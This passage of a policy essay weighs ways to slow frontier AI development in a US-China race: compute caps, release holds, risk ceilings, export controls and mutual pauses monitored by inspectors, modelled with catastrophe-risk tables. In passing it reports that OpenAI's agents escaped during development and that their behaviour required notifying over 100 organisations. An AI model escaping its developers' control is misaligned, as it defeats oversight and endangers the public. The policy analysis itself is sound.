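Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both labs have equally capable models. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and in Gan's model research speed also grows with the square root of compute.

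The American lab could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its compute (1 divided by 3.5), and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, or 57% of its own total, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and Parrack says its lead would grow.

That last claim holds only if the Chinese lab copies little. Suppose that copying supplies half of the Chinese lab's progress, so that it advances twice as fast as it would through its own research alone. An American lab that uses twice as much research compute advances only 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab would without copying, so the gap shrinks. Under Gan's equation, it levels off at about 40% of its original size. If the American lab only matches Chinese research compute, the gap keeps shrinking towards zero, though the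 Chinese lab never overtakes. On these figures, using twice China's research compute widens the American lead only if copying supplies less than about 30% of Chinese progress. The leader's better models would also speed up its research, so it would keep more of its lead than these results suggest.

Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a company down overall, because a steadier company might avoid setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about the behaviour of its agents. If pacing doesn't reduce overall speed, though, it wouldn't delay dangerous AI either, and its benefit would have to come from doing the same work more safely.

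He considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail. One is that China pools its compute while American companies can't. If pooling gave the strongest Chinese developer four times its present compute, it would have slightly more than a leading American lab, and a capped lab could not keep up. The United States would still have nine times as much compute as China in total, so it could lift the cap or let its own companies pool theirs.

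Export controls could also fail while the United States is slowing down. If the Chinese lab's compute doubled, the American lab would need 57% of its own compute to match it, instead of 29%. Parrack describes the compute lead as several years long, which should leave time to respond, and a lab that has moved chips to safety work can move them back. There could be less time if China is buying American chips, because large sales could close the gap much faster than Chinese factories could.

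The United States might also lose its lead by accident. By Parrack's figures, even if Chinese models were just as good, it could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough for several AI defenders per Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China would. Greater numbers would be a good defense against a rival with equal models but a poor one against a rival with a better model, since nine times as many defenders could all miss the same flaw.

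### What the compute ratios count

Parrack's ratio of nine to one compares the two countries' total AI compute, as does the ratio of about ten to one in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. IFP's 16 to one compares only what the leading AI companies on each side can use, including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Some sources, including 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, quote it as a ratio between the countries. Nine to one and 16 to one can both be right if the leading American companies control a larger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese companies do of theirs.

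The 3.5-to-one ratio compares two individual labs, so it depends on which labs are chosen. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A Chinese company with far more chips than those two would be a closer match to Anthropic. The lab-to-lab ratio is the relevant one for research speed, while the national total matters for how many AI workers each country can run.

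### Longer holds before release

A government could instead let companies build at full speed but make them test finished models for longer before release. Followers would then have to wait longer for new models to learn from. In an example from ChinaTalk, copying and similar help are worth about six months of progress to China, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese companies then get new models to copy roughly six months later, so the gap between the best public American and Chinese models may barely change.

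If American developers hold back releases, their internal lead should stay steady and might grow, because they can still use their newest models while their rivals wait. A hold is therefore the only one of these slowdowns that may leave the leader further ahead. American companies would lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

But a hold doesn't delay the first dangerous system. In the two-company example, the leader still builds it in month 24 and keeps it in-house. This protects the public more from criminals misusing the model, but doesn't protect it from a model that escapes during development, as OpenAI's agents did. Longer holds also hide what the leader has built, which makes mutual restraint harder to maintain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

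ChinaTalk suggests combining holds with limits on compute. The limits would delay dangerous AI but shrink the lead, and the holds would restore some of that lead by giving followers less to copy.

### Late slowing with a rival at full speed

Gan compares several of these rules when the follower keeps racing. His model covers the period in the AI Futures Project's worked example. At each moment, a country's AI has a hazard of

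hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, and *S* is safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. The follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. Gan's main results assume that once one country finishes, the other's AI is no longer a danger, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against it.

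| What the leader does | Chance of a catastrophe anywhere | Part of that chance due to the follower's AI | Follower's shortest catch-up time along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 9.9 months |
| Keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 1.5 months |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 36 points | 3.9 months |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety and the rest on customers | 41% | 31 points | 4.5 months |
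| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | None |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves all compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | None |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the lag would lower it to 68%. With a racing follower, both rules raise the chance that someone causes one. They slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to almost catch up, using systems that are just as capable but much less safe, and the world is exposed to both developers' systems for longer.

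Compute minimums spread the delay over the whole period. The leader gains safety knowledge before the most dangerous stage and spends no extra time in it, so the chance of catastrophe falls by about half. The two pauses show that how the leader uses the time matters more than the pause itself. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers, but in Gan's model this loses most of the benefit.

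These results seem to contradict the advice to save slowing for the late period. The conflict is partly about what "late" means. Gan's model starts when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, which Stein-Perlman might well count as the late period. Gan warns against slowing in the last few months of that period, when a less careful rival is close.

The rest of the conflict comes from his assumptions. He assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it happens, whereas people who want to save the lead for later expect late research to be much more productive. He also places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed passes through in about three months, so lingering there is very dangerous. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time for the leader to begin its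 one pause moves from the start to about month 15.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the leader can protect the world by finishing first. When Gan drops that assumption, the ceiling leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%, the same as in a race, while the lag lowers it to 97% and the compute minimums lower it to 86%.

The percentages describe an invented scenario, so only the mechanism deserves much weight. A late slowdown is dangerous when a careless follower is close behind and doesn't slow too. The advice to wait could still be right if the follower is far behind or late research is far more productive. Lifland's group has shifted its views in line with Gan's results. In August it called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime, but by December Lifland preferred capping research compute to blocking models that lack proof of safety.

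### Holding followers back

A leader can make up for some of its lost margin by slowing its followers. The table shows how much this would add to the 12-month catch-up time in Gan's model.

| Measure against the follower | Added catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29% |
| Halving the growth of its research capacity | 1.3 months | 24% |
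| Cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter | 1.5 months | 24% |
| Halving the rate at which it copies the leader | 2.9 months | 18% |

Export controls on chips act mainly on the follower's own research, while better security and limits on distillation act on copying. The comparison favours measures against copying, but halving one may be much harder than halving the other, and Gan leaves out the cost of each. Slowing the growth of the follower's capacity also takes time to have an effect, because the follower keeps the capacity it already has. Small cuts of equal size have about the same effect. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's own research or its copying by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the lead.

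In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour extending the American lead because a longer lead would leave more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in talks.

The objection is that these measures may intensify the race the slowdown is meant to calm, as China's complaints about chip controls suggest. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind much of American policy that whoever builds human-level AI first wins everything. Controls also give a rival more reason to stop relying on American technology. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips and adapting its software so it no longer depends on Nvidia's. If that succeeds, future export controls will have less effect.

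Amodei wants export controls and a slowdown at the same time. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China. A pause is most likely to persuade others if it comes first, but it uses up part of the lead before anyone knows how China will respond. Better security is the easiest measure to defend under either plan, because companies have reason to protect their models anyway and China would find it harder to call that containment.

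### Conditional restraint

Fist and colleagues want any measure to avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries". One way is to make a slowdown depend on something a government can observe.

A rule can depend on how dangerous AI research has become. IFP suggests setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would push it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, or to work that makes further automation safer. Until then, the rule would not slow the leader. But it might first apply late, with a follower close behind. In Gan's model, slowing alone does the most harm at that point.

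A slowdown can instead depend on the size of the lead. A government might limit companies to half their normal research compute while the follower is more than six months behind, limit them to three-quarters while it is three to six months behind, and lift the limit when the gap is smaller. The leader would then slow most when it was least likely to be overtaken. This is a more precise form of Lifland's fallback, which is to go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

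Such a rule needs a measure that neither side can easily distort. Estimates of the American lead range from about four to nine months, so under these thresholds officials could defend either limit. A follower that wanted the leader to stay slow could also hide its best models. Catch-up time would be a better trigger than the lead, but it is even harder to measure.

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers controls that a government can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. Nobody knows exactly when the most valuable months for safety work will come, so a complete pause may start too early and may even leave less time later. An adjustable cap lets a government start gently and tighten it as it learns more.

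A rule can also become stricter as rivals adopt it. For example, a company might wait 14 days alone, 60 to 90 days once a law binds its domestic competitors, and longer once foreign developers agree to the same. It would then lose only a little of its lead before others joined. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes Amodei's plan for international agreements, which also becomes more demanding in stages. Countries would begin by banning narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. They might then agree to test models before release, and later to limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little.

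Conditions can also loosen restraint. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours. If several companies had such clauses, one such release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

### Matched slowdowns

When all the main developers slow together, nobody's lead has to shrink. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone for 12 months. But the two countries can pause together for longer, whereas a leader pausing alone for more than 12 months would be overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%, provided that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance is 79%, because the follower still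 has to pass through the most dangerous stage.

Even a mutual pause can become harder to sustain, because growing compute shortens the time a cheating country needs to catch up. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, and requiring both countries to do the same verified safety research delays it to about 25. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement can't work at the original monitoring cost. Gan invented the values for winning, surviving and monitoring, so the dates are only illustrative, but a treaty that also limited the growth of compute would remove the cause of the problem.

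The AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence would need a five-year pause, about three times as long as Gan's agreement lasts at its original monitoring cost. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Both countries would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

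### The measures side by side

The table assumes a follower outside the rule that doesn't choose to slow down, except in the row on matched restraint.

| Measure | Whom it binds | How it slows them | Frontier delay | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's pause | That company | It stops some training or research | At most its margin over the next company, and only days if research continues | Shrinks against every rival, with domestic ones the first threat |
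| Waiting period before new models do research | All developers in the country | Their research relies on older models | About 2 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Domestic order stays the same, and the national lead shrinks by up to the length of the delay |
| Cap on research compute | All developers in the country | They run fewer experiments and smaller training runs | Grows with the depth and length of the cap, and starts early | The national lead shrinks gradually, and lasts if the leader still outpaces the follower's own research |
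| Monthly risk ceiling | All developers in the country | They slow most as their models become most dangerous | Mostly late | Shrinks most near the end, when a close follower is most dangerous |
| Longer hold before release | All developers in the country | Models reach the public later, but work inside continues | None for the first dangerous system | Holds steady or grows inside the companies |
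| Matched restraint | The leader and the rivals that join | Whatever they agree on | The longest, if it holds | Unchanged at first, but growing compute shortens the time to respond to cheating |
| Export controls, security and limits on copying | Followers | They have fewer chips or less to copy | None unless the leader also slows | Grows, but rivals may become less willing to cooperate |
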